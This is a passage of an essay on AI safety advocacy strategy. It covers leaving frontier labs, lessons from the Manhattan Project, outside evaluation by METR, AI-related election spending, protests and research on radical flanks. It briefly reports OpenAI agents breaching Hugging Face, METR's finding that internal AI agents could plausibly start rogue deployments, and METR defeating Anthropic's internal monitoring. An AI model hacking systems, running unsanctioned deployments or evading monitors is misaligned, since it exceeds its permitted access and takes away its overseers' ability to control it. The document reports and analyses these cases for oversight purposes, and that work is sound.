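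Bengio has an interest in the answer. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it lacked "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He was open about this, and a nonprofit's founder doesn't get rich by recruiting, but founders tend to overrate their own projects. His interest has little bearing on whether safety teams are slowing the labs, which readers can judge for themselves. It matters more to his claim that LawZero has a "more certain path" to safe AI, and a potential recruit should want better evidence for that claim than Bengio's confidence.

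The three dismissed researchers are an awkward case for both sides. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz says they were central to the July letter, the investigation of the Hugging Face breach and the campaign to keep models' reasoning visible. They could hardly have done all that from outside OpenAI. Bengio's supporters can reply that OpenAI then dismissed them, but by then they had already helped expose the breach. A researcher who had taken Bengio's advice a year earlier would have missed that chance.

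Saunders is more selective and thinks leaving is the safest default when managers withhold information from someone, cut them off from power, or make bad decisions that nobody corrects. Under this rule, a safety researcher would stay if their warnings still changed decisions, but leave if the lab had come to tolerate their objections and ignore them.

Bengio's appeal is most persuasive for people who train the models, because when they leave, the lab loses their skills but keeps its safety team. The lab also needs these people most, so their demands may have the most influence while they still work there. It would make sense for them to say, preferably as a group, what would persuade them to stay, and to resign if the lab refuses.

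### Rotblat and the scientists who petitioned

Lab employees often compare themselves to the scientists of the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first. He left late that year, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience.

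Rotblat left quietly. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure had no noticeable effect on the project, which tested a bomb seven months later. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some of the others had stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives, and some because they feared for their careers.

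The physicist Leo Szilard stayed and objected. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had been given detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition never reached Truman, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Saunders writes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, responded to the petition by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

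Neither leaving nor objecting from inside changed what the project did. Both came late, since the bomb had been built and tested by the time of the petition. Both were also secret, so the public could not pressure the government. Coxon acted publicly, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* tried to avoid being late by asking for the means to slow down before they were sure they would need them.

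Both groups had more influence after the war. Scientists from the project lobbied Congress and helped put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. Rotblat turned to medical physics and spent decades running the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving in 1944 gave him moral authority as well as a clearer conscience, but that authority took years to affect policy. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may not have that long.

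## Dealing with labs and their staff from outside

Most AI safety advocates will never work at a frontier lab, but many have friends who do. Some also advise the labs, test their models or take money from their staff. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine a similar arrangement in the oil industry. Oil companies would work on "fossil fuel capabilities", groups such as Greenpeace would work on "fossil fuel safety", and all of them would go to the same parties as members of one fossil fuel community.

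### The fossil fuel community

Alexander took the case for hostility seriously. People who think that AI could end the world, and that nobody yet knows how to align it, should want more time, and a friend who builds bigger models is using up that time. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, which he thought would lose the campaigners all their support. But they could lobby for regulation, or show the friend mild disapproval instead of admiring the new project.

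Alexander still opposed open conflict, mainly because he thought shaming only works on people who can feel shame. The leading labs in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and people worried about AI had helped to found all of them. If a campaign slowed those labs down, the lead might pass to Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about extinction irresponsible, or eventually to China. Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a delay of thirty years might change the answer.

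His other reasons were the practical benefits of staying friendly with the labs. The labs funded their safety teams well and gave them the latest models. Some were considering a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and labs might accept regulation they had helped draft. Campaigners also needed recruits from the many AI researchers who had no strong view about safety, and an open fight might lead those researchers to see campaigners the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

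Some of this no longer holds. The industry's backers started a fight when they set up Leading the Future, so campaigners can no longer avoid one just by being polite. Criticism of the labs has become much harsher since 2022, but AI researchers don't seem to have united against it. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and The Irish Times reports that many agreed AI development was going too fast.

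The argument about who would take the lead has become stronger in one respect. Chinese start-ups now have competitive models, so a lab that slowed down alone might lose its lead in months. Campaigners can avoid giving the lead to whichever lab is least responsive to shaming by pressing all the labs at once for a joint slowdown or a law. The companies reportedly worry that an agreement among themselves would break antitrust law, so outsiders could usefully ask the government to remove that obstacle.

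Alexander's point about access has lost none of its force. Outsiders can study a lab's unreleased models only if the lab lets them.

### Should advocates shun people who work at labs?

Geoffrey Miller, who took the case against superintelligence to the National Conservatism conference, thinks campaigners have been far too polite to lab staff. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, he argues that the public judges a threat by how the people who announce it behave. Parents who believed somebody was endangering their children would denounce that person, so campaigners seem insincere when they say the labs may kill everyone's children and then have dinner with the staff. Miller wants advocates to call lab employees, including safety researchers, evil and ostracise them, and later to offer them redemption if they blow the whistle.

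Friendly ties have helped the labs. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* reports that prominent people in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply to the new company and that wealthy allies invested in it. The ties were also personal. According to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, Dario Amodei shared a house with Holden Karnofsky while advising Karnofsky's grant-maker, Open Philanthropy.

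Such ties may also keep people quiet. *Selling out to AI companies is bad* (2025) argues that many people in AI safety don't speak out because they hope for a lab job, want to work with lab staff, or trust friends who think well of the labs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this can happen to anyone who deals with powerful institutions, and that it seemed to him a bigger problem for people who want jobs in AI policy. Another participant in the discussion suspected that almost everyone overestimates their influence on others and underestimates others' influence on them. When an advocate keeps up a friendship to change a lab employee's mind, the employee may also be trying to change the advocate's.

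Shunning people also has drawbacks. One reader of Miller's post thought that campaigners should call a lab researcher's work evil, but not the researcher. People can gradually change their minds about their work, but someone who has been called evil will probably stop listening. Miller answered that he *wanted* to close off communication, because a decade of it had achieved nothing.

An alignment researcher at OpenAI also replied, doubting that stigma would work and comparing it to the tactics of the animal rights group PETA. By then the discussion had turned to whether Adolf Eichmann was evil, and the researcher, who had lost many relatives in the Holocaust, found the implied comparison abhorrent. People under pressure have an obvious motive for saying that pressure doesn't work. But this researcher read the forum by choice and had preordered Nate Soares's book, and the thread made them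 less willing to talk to its participants.

Miller's claim that communication has achieved nothing is also hard to reconcile with the events of 2026. Jacob Coxon consulted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, before resigning from Anthropic, and two of the safety researchers who left that summer joined METR. People thinking of leaving a lab need somebody outside to talk to, and they are less likely to approach people who have spent years calling them traitors.

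Those who defend social pressure sometimes cite FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its executives misused customers' money. FTX's founder was a major donor to effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. A contributor to *Please don't criticize EAs who sell out* argues that confronting individual employees with any suspicions could have been extremely valuable. This is a good reason to ask friends awkward questions, but it gives little support to shunning them, since people can only confront somebody who still speaks to them.

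Alexander's worry about shame applies to individuals as well as companies. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees care what AI safety advocates think, and 60 of those 100 work on safety. If advocates shun everybody and half of the 100 resign, the lab loses 30 safety researchers and 20 other people. If advocates disapprove only of capability work and half of the other 40 resign, the lab loses the same 20 people but keeps its whole safety team. Anyone who thinks safety teams do net harm would prefer the first result, but for everyone else it makes sense to direct the pressure at particular jobs.

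*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that promoting enmity makes catastrophe more likely. It distinguishes enmity from conflict, since parties in conflict can still look for an outcome that suits both, which enemies rarely do. *How to think about enemies* takes nearly the opposite view, that many nice, clever people get exploited because they refuse to see any group as an enemy. Both could be right about different targets. Leading the Future exists to defeat politicians who regulate AI, and campaigners would be foolish to treat it as a friend who has misunderstood, but it may be reasonable to treat a 27-year-old lab engineer with doubts that way.

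In *AI safety advocates should consider providing gentle pushback*, the writer disapproved of a letter that many people they knew at OpenAI had signed. The writer planned a "gentle but probing conversation" with each of them, stopping short of anything that would damage the friendship. This seems about right. An advocate can attend a lab employee's wedding and still not congratulate them on a promotion to lead a bigger training run. But the evidence is all anecdotal, and some people may leave only after losing friends by staying.

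### Testing the labs' models from outside

METR, probably the best-known outside evaluator, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. The terms of its work with labs have improved a good deal since it began. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it had found, and it asked people not to call the work an audit.

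METR got much better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report that no company could veto. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to stop.

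No company would have chosen that conclusion for itself, so METR evidently did not stay silent in exchange for access. But METR admits that its need for good relationships affected the work. It challenged relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. These decisions are understandable, but the missing comparisons are a loss, because legislators and job applicants would like to know which company is the most dangerous.

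METR also let any company withdraw without public notice before approving the disclosure of its information. This could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose one lab in five has a serious problem, METR always finds it, and half of the labs with a problem then withdraw. Out of every 100 labs, 80 sound ones and 10 with problems would appear in METR's reports. Readers would think 11% of labs have a serious problem, when the true figure is 20%. Four companies stayed in the 2026 exercise, but readers cannot know whether a fifth left.

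Good relationships with labs also help outsiders find problems. An Anthropic employee suggested that METR try to defeat the company's internal monitoring. A METR researcher spent three weeks on this and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR published in March 2026. In October, METR also published a critical review of OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably not have invited this work from a campaign group that had spent the year calling lab employees evil.

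The access comes with secrecy. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would be unlikely to share such models without this secrecy, but it means few colleagues can check the researchers' judgment.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it would accept donations from lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now takes no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and it has never accepted funding from the companies themselves. It can afford this rule because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still uses large amounts of free computing from the labs, provided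 as tokens for running their models. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. This access is harder to replace than money because no other donor can supply an unreleased OpenAI model.

Other researchers feel the same pull. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that work done without access to the labs' models feels less relevant to some of them.

The labs also gain from these arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company invites outside experts partly to "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. That trust is deserved if the testers can publish unfavorable results, but people may trust a company more than they should if it can withdraw or remove details without telling the public.

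A law could make evaluators less dependent on labs' goodwill. After the Hugging Face breach, METR urged independent investigations of such incidents, and OpenAI agreed to let METR assess its models' behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Illinois went part of the way in 2026, when it passed the country's first law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*.

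A commentary in Fortune (2026) expresses hope that federal legislation will make verification a profession like financial auditing, and that insurers could then use its findings to price the risk of an AI catastrophe. Financial auditing is not an entirely reassuring model, since Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning tens of millions of dollars a year from the company. If a lab must hire an auditor but can choose and replace it, the auditor still has a reason to please the lab. It would help more if a regulator assigned the evaluators and guaranteed their access.

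### Political money and the New York primary

The AI industry now funds both sides of the argument about regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the advocacy group of the Public First network, which opposes Leading the Future. By late June 2026, super PACs in favour of AI safety had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, and those against heavy regulation had spent $22 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

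The two sides spent most heavily on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had written one of the country's first AI safety laws. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and groups on the safety side spent $19 million to help him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among Leading the Future's donors, but not OpenAI itself, so it is slightly misleading to describe the contest as Anthropic against OpenAI, as news reports often did.

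Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" and promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

The result doesn't show that the safety groups' money was useless. Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor, Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to help him, and most people expected him to win. Bores might have done much worse without the money, or without the attention that Leading the Future's attacks brought him. AI was also not on most voters' minds, ranking 29th out of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people.

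Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says the defeat is unlikely to frighten future candidates away from AI safety. Leicht is more worried. He thinks AI money makes every race it touches about AI, which scares politicians off the subject. According to The Verge Today (2026), Bores had not planned to centre his campaign on AI safety, but the rival super PACs forced the AI safety label on him. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* (2026) reports his claim that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. Bores had an interest in presenting his race as a test of courage, but his account matches Leicht's.

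Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks both networks are mainly sending signals to other politicians. Leading the Future threatens anyone who regulates AI without consulting the industry, and Public First promises to protect the politicians it threatens. If so, Public First may have been right to spend heavily even on a candidate who was likely to lose, because politicians would otherwise learn that nobody helps the people Leading the Future attacks. But politicians have less reason to rely on a promise of protection after the protected candidate has lost.

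AI safety advocacy may get much more money, because Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to go public within about a year. That would make many of their employees very rich, and some of them want better AI policy. Leicht fears that the few existing safety groups would get most of the money and spend it on contests like the one in New York, where opponents can cancel a large effort with a much smaller one. He argues that it costs a moderate amount to give politicians a reason to care about AI safety and a way of talking about it that suits their voters. Getting them elected can cost far more, and $19 million was not enough for Bores. He would therefore spend first on persuading politicians in every camp. He advises future donors to say now what they will fund, so that organisations have time to build a reputation before the money arrives.

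Leicht admits that this may look elitist and undemocratic. He replies that the donations will come anyway and will do less damage if they reach every political camp. That is a reason to prepare for the money, but each group still has to decide whether to accept it.

### When a donation corrupts

A donation corrupts a group if the group changes its findings or demands to please the donor, even if nobody proposes a bargain. If one donor supplies $6 million of a group's $10 million budget, the director knows what would happen if that donor lost interest, and may drop a critical paragraph without discussing it. A donor who gives $200,000 has far less influence. METR's old rule was too loose by this standard, because a group that lost nearly half its income would have to dismiss many people.

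A donor's financial interests also matter. Lab employees usually own shares in their company, and a pause on frontier training would make those shares less valuable. Leicht's proposal for many separate funding channels would make groups less dependent on any one donor, but a hundred donors who all own Anthropic shares have the same financial interest. Selling the shares largely removes that interest, so groups could prefer cash gifts from people who have sold, and immediately sell any shares they receive. However, if an employee who still holds shares pays for a campaign to halt training, they are acting against their own financial interest, which is fairly good evidence that they are sincere.

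Anthropic's $20 million donation raises a different problem, because Anthropic wants a particular law. Its leaked draft bill included preemption, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Leicht describes as connected to Public First, had attacked Lori Trahan over preemption only months earlier. If ARI criticizes a weak bill from Anthropic as harshly as it criticized Trahan's draft, the donation has probably not bought much. If ARI is more lenient with Anthropic, people will reasonably suspect that the donation is why, even if there was another reason.

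Disclosure lets outsiders make that kind of check. Epoch AI's *Support us* page, for example, lists every donation of $70,000 or more to the research group, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A reader who worries about Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic at least knows to look for their influence in Epoch AI's work. But naming a donor doesn't make the recipient less dependent on it, so groups also need other safeguards.

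| Danger | Safeguard | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group can't survive without one donor | A low cap on each donor's share of the budget | Different donors may have the same interest |
| The donor gains from a softer finding | Refusing money from labs and their staff, as METR does | Dependence on the labs for access to models |
| Outsiders don't know about the gift | A public list of donors, as at Epoch AI | Readers have to judge the influence themselves |
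| The group hopes for another gift | One payment that covers several years, without conditions | The hope returns when the money runs low |
| The group holds donated shares | Selling them at once | The donor may still hold others |

Not every group needs all of these. An evaluator should refuse all lab money, because its findings are useful only if people believe them. A campaign group that asks for a pause can more easily accept a lab employee's donation, if it publishes the gift and could manage without it. Its supporters would notice if it quietly dropped that demand, whereas hardly anyone can tell when an evaluator leaves a sentence out.

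These safeguards would not stop election spending from becoming a campaign issue. Even if Public First named every donor and took no instructions from any of them, a candidate like Lasher could still win applause by telling the AI companies to keep out.

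## Protest and its effect on moderates

Protesters don't need access to the labs, and they need far less money than a super PAC. People who fear AI have marched past the labs, fasted outside them and chained a front door shut, and one man is accused of firebombing a chief executive's home. These methods are meant to change different things.

| Method | AI example | What it mainly tries to change |
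| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful protest | Marches past the labs' offices | Public opinion and the political agenda |
| Hunger strike | Fasts outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The consciences of executives and staff |
| Civil disobedience, or openly breaking a law on grounds of conscience | Chaining OpenAI's doors | The company's costs, and public attention through arrests and trials |
| Violence | The attack on Sam Altman's home | How safe people at the labs feel |

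Transformer notes that PauseAI does not let its members break the law. Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban on developing AI, accepts civil disobedience but rejects violence.

### Marches and hunger strikes

In its best-known campaign of 2025, PauseAI asked Google to keep a promise it had made with other companies at a summit in Seoul the year before, to publish information about how they assess their models for severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices in June, and about 60 British parliamentarians signed its open letter in August. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

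The campaign does not seem to have won a concession, but it did get dozens of legislators to take a position on a technical question about model testing. The narrow demand probably helped, because a politician can ask a company to keep its word without believing that AI will kill everyone.

In September 2025, a member of Stop AI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Michael Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind, where he wanted the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other labs did too. Neither lab agreed to anything. But when a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause the following January, he answered "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). He might well have said the same without the hunger strikes, since he had signed the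 statement on extinction risk in 2023.

Trazzi then organised a group called Stop the AI Race around the same idea. It asks the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. On 21 March 2026 its supporters marched from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's, then to xAI's. Trazzi counted nearly 200 people and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, while Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) put the crowd in the dozens. None of the companies responded directly to the demand.

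The demand suits the stag hunt described earlier, because a lab that made the pledge would give up nothing unless all its rivals did the same. An executive who blames the race on competitors would therefore find it hard to refuse. But the same condition weakens the pledge, because an executive who expects xAI or a Chinese lab to hold out can sign without expecting to pause. Nobody has settled what "credibly" would require, either. The pledge would be more useful if signatories also had to help work out how to verify a pause.

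Later marches had bigger crowds and more demands. Financial Express reports about 400 people on 11 July, although Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives a lower figure. Some marchers cared more about rents, jobs or the environment than about extinction, and broad coalitions risk diluting their aims in this way. Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Dario Amodei.

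On 17 September dozens of people marched past OpenAI and Anthropic to City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. They also wanted a global treaty and called on lab employees to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The march coincided with Dreamforce, a technology conference that had brought about 43,000 people to the city.

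Even the largest of these crowds was tiny compared with the number of Americans who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, explained that the people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

### The blockade of OpenAI

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. The police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, so officers cut the chain and cited them. The blockade can't have disrupted OpenAI's work much, since it took place on a weekend.

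One of the protesters, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She argued necessity, the defence that a person may break a law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her about how hard it would be to guarantee that future systems are safe. The jury still convicted her of four misdemeanours, as CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports. The judge later dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds.

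Kaufmyn began serving a 14-day sentence on 14 August 2026, though credits reduced it to seven days, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. The judge also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

Kaufmyn told reporters that the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans", but the jurors could have reached it without dismissing the danger. A necessity defence normally fails if the defendant had a lawful alternative, and the police had offered her one a few feet away. She would also have had to show that padlocking one door could reduce the danger from superintelligence.

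NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes David Krueger, the researcher who wants an indefinite moratorium, as saying Kaufmyn could go down in history as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks's arrest in 1955 started a boycott that kept most black passengers off Montgomery's buses for a year. About 20 people came to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* says Stop AI has struggled to gain traction in the city despite growing public anger about AI. Her jail term did get the group coverage as far away as India, which the blockade alone had not.

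Stop AI had already begun to shift its attention from the companies to the city's legislators, who Kaufmyn says are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Security put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, whom they also linked to a threat to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and that details about his mental health emerged in court.

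The suspect had written online about human extinction and praised people willing to kill for their ideas. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he had also used PauseAI's public Discord server, where he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

PauseAI condemned the attack and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. It said the man had posted 34 messages over about two years and had no other involvement with the group. After the attack, a moderator banned his account and started to delete his messages, as was routine, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

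Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence then too.

Altman wrote that fear about AI "is justified" but that he had underestimated the power of words. He complained about an "incendiary" article about him and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*. PauseAI, by contrast, argued that frightened people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to take part.

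Both could be right about some people, but this case gives little support to PauseAI's argument. The suspect had found a peaceful group and a moderator had warned him, but if the charges are true, neither stopped him. The case is also weak evidence against PauseAI, because thousands of people have read the same warnings about extinction without attacking anyone.

Violence would be a poor strategy even without the moral objection. Burning an executive's house would not slow a company with thousands of employees, or its rivals. Researchers have found that nonviolent campaigns are about twice as likely as violent ones to achieve their goals.

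### What radicals do to the rest of a movement

A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme aims or methods than the rest. It might help the moderates by making them seem reasonable in comparison, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the radicals' bad reputation spreads to the whole movement.

Waging Nonviolence (2022) credits the term to the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that the moderate groups received more money when radical activity peaked. That is consistent with a positive effect, but donors were also watching police attack peaceful marchers on television, which could have been enough to make them give.

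Experiments can separate these causes, and they show fairly consistently that radicals damage their own popularity. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered, with a total of 3,399 participants. People read about protests for causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion, and they supported a movement less if its members blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of the six experiments they also became less sympathetic to the cause, largely regardless of their earlier views. They saw the extreme acts as immoral and so identified less with the people who committed them.

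Extreme protest can reduce public support for a movement, but it can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Many activists seem unaware of this dilemma. In a pilot survey of 121 activists described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they expected it to increase public support.

In a critique summarised in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, James Ozden, who researches protest movements, objects that everyone in an experiment reads about a protest. In real life, hardly anyone hears about a quiet march, but millions may hear about a blockade. This is a fair point about attention, but if each person who hears about a blockade becomes slightly more hostile, reaching ten times as many people produces ten times as much hostility. The extra coverage helps if the cause gains more from getting people to think about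 it than it loses from annoying them.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in two experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, about 1,100 people read a randomly assigned description of an animal rights group. The group sought either better treatment of farm animals or an end to all human use of animals. It either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks in blood, with some members advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment was preregistered and used climate groups instead.

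| Average support | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group (animal rights) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Moderate group (animal rights) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Moderate group (climate, out of 100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Both moderate groups gained support from the contrast, but the effect was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The radical animal rights group lost about four times as much support as its moderate counterpart gained. The design also favours a positive result, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made comparing them almost unavoidable.

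The first group's tactics affected support for the moderates more than its aims did. A radical aim made the group itself much less popular but had no clear effect on support for the moderates. Radical tactics raised that support from 4.90 to 5.32 when the first group's aim was moderate, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when its aim was radical too. This difference would be awkward for Stop AI, whose aims and tactics are both radical, but it falls just short of statistical significance and may be due to chance.

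In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before the campaign and again about two weeks later. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest. A United Nations climate summit during the same weeks might explain some of the rise. But the increase was linked to people becoming more aware of Just Stop Oil, so the summit is less likely to explain all of it.

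Other researchers have not found the effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, had people read about protesters who blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the less willing participants were to join the climate movement or support policies such as a carbon tax, and they did not view a more moderate group more favorably. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants disliked activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but showed no sign of turning against the wider movement.

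These results suggest that a disruptive protest will make the protesters unpopular and may slightly help moderates. Two of the positive results are not fully independent, because Brent Simpson worked on both. None of the studies shows how firebombing a house would affect moderates.

Attention may matter more than either effect. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021, and the public disliked it. The group said it had failed, but Transformer reports that the nonprofit Social Change Lab, in its research, credited the protests with drawing attention to home insulation, which moderate groups then used to win policy changes. A cause that nobody has heard of can gain a lot this way and turn moderate later. AI safety was less well known when Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors than it was by the end of 2026.

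There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI protest, so for now advocates have to argue from other movements.

### Can the public tell the groups apart?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the moderates as clearly distinct. Few people in Britain, for example, would confuse the moderate Friends of the Earth with the more radical Just Stop Oil. Leicht argues that AI safety groups lack this separation, and he thinks the public is very unlikely to see them as distinct when the same funders pay for the protesters and the policy experts.

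The groups share people as well. Leicht complains that MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, had also begun to train people for movement-building. Hindustan Times reports that a MATS fellow was among the marchers in July 2026. A programme isn't responsible for a march that one of its researchers joins in their free time, but a hostile official might blame it anyway. According to Leicht, senior members of the Trump administration already watch where safety groups get their money and dismiss advice that they can trace to the main funders.

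A simple example shows how much depends on separation. Suppose that a blockade raises support for a moderate group by 3 percentage points among people who see the two groups as separate, roughly the gain that Friends of the Earth made. Suppose also that it costs the moderates 12 points among people who think the groups are the same. If *q* is the share who think so, the overall change in points is:

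3(1 − *q*) − 12*q* = 3 − 15*q*

The blockade then helps the moderates only if fewer than one person in five confuses the groups. The figure of 12 is invented, and the true one could be much smaller. But moderates who rely on a few dozen officials have less room for error than this calculation suggests, because losing two or three of them could matter more than any change in public opinion.

Leicht also worries about astroturfing, the manufacture of fake grassroots support. He thinks senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws partly because public opposition looked genuine. A politician who sees 5,000 people protesting against AI cares less about their votes than about the many other voters who may feel the same way. But the politician will stop treating the protest as a sign of wider opposition if it turns out that a foundation recruited the protesters. The industry could then use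 the discovery to discredit people who had opposed AI all along.

His last objection is that movements need a fixed demand, whereas useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, or at a set amount of training computation, would have been defending a demand that no longer made sense by 2025. He would prefer narrow organisations that each speak for a real constituency, such as young people or artists. One reader pointed out that the coalition behind Brexit had moved on to new demands within a decade, but thought that such movements rarely produced good policy.

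John Sherman of the AI Risk Network angrily told Leicht that everyone has a right to an opinion on whether their children survive, and that politicians will do nothing without public pressure. He also asked whether any mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses. Leicht answered that he welcomed people who got involved on their own initiative and objected only to building a movement strategically. He thinks nobody needs to build one if Sherman is right about how much the public cares.

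Leicht's distinction is too sharp. Rosa Parks had been secretary of her local branch of the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, and had attended a workshop for activists months before her arrest. Local groups then organised the Montgomery bus boycott and the car pools that kept it going. The black passengers' anger was still real. Concealment would discredit an AI campaign, so a group that names its funders and has members who would turn up unpaid has a good answer to the charge.

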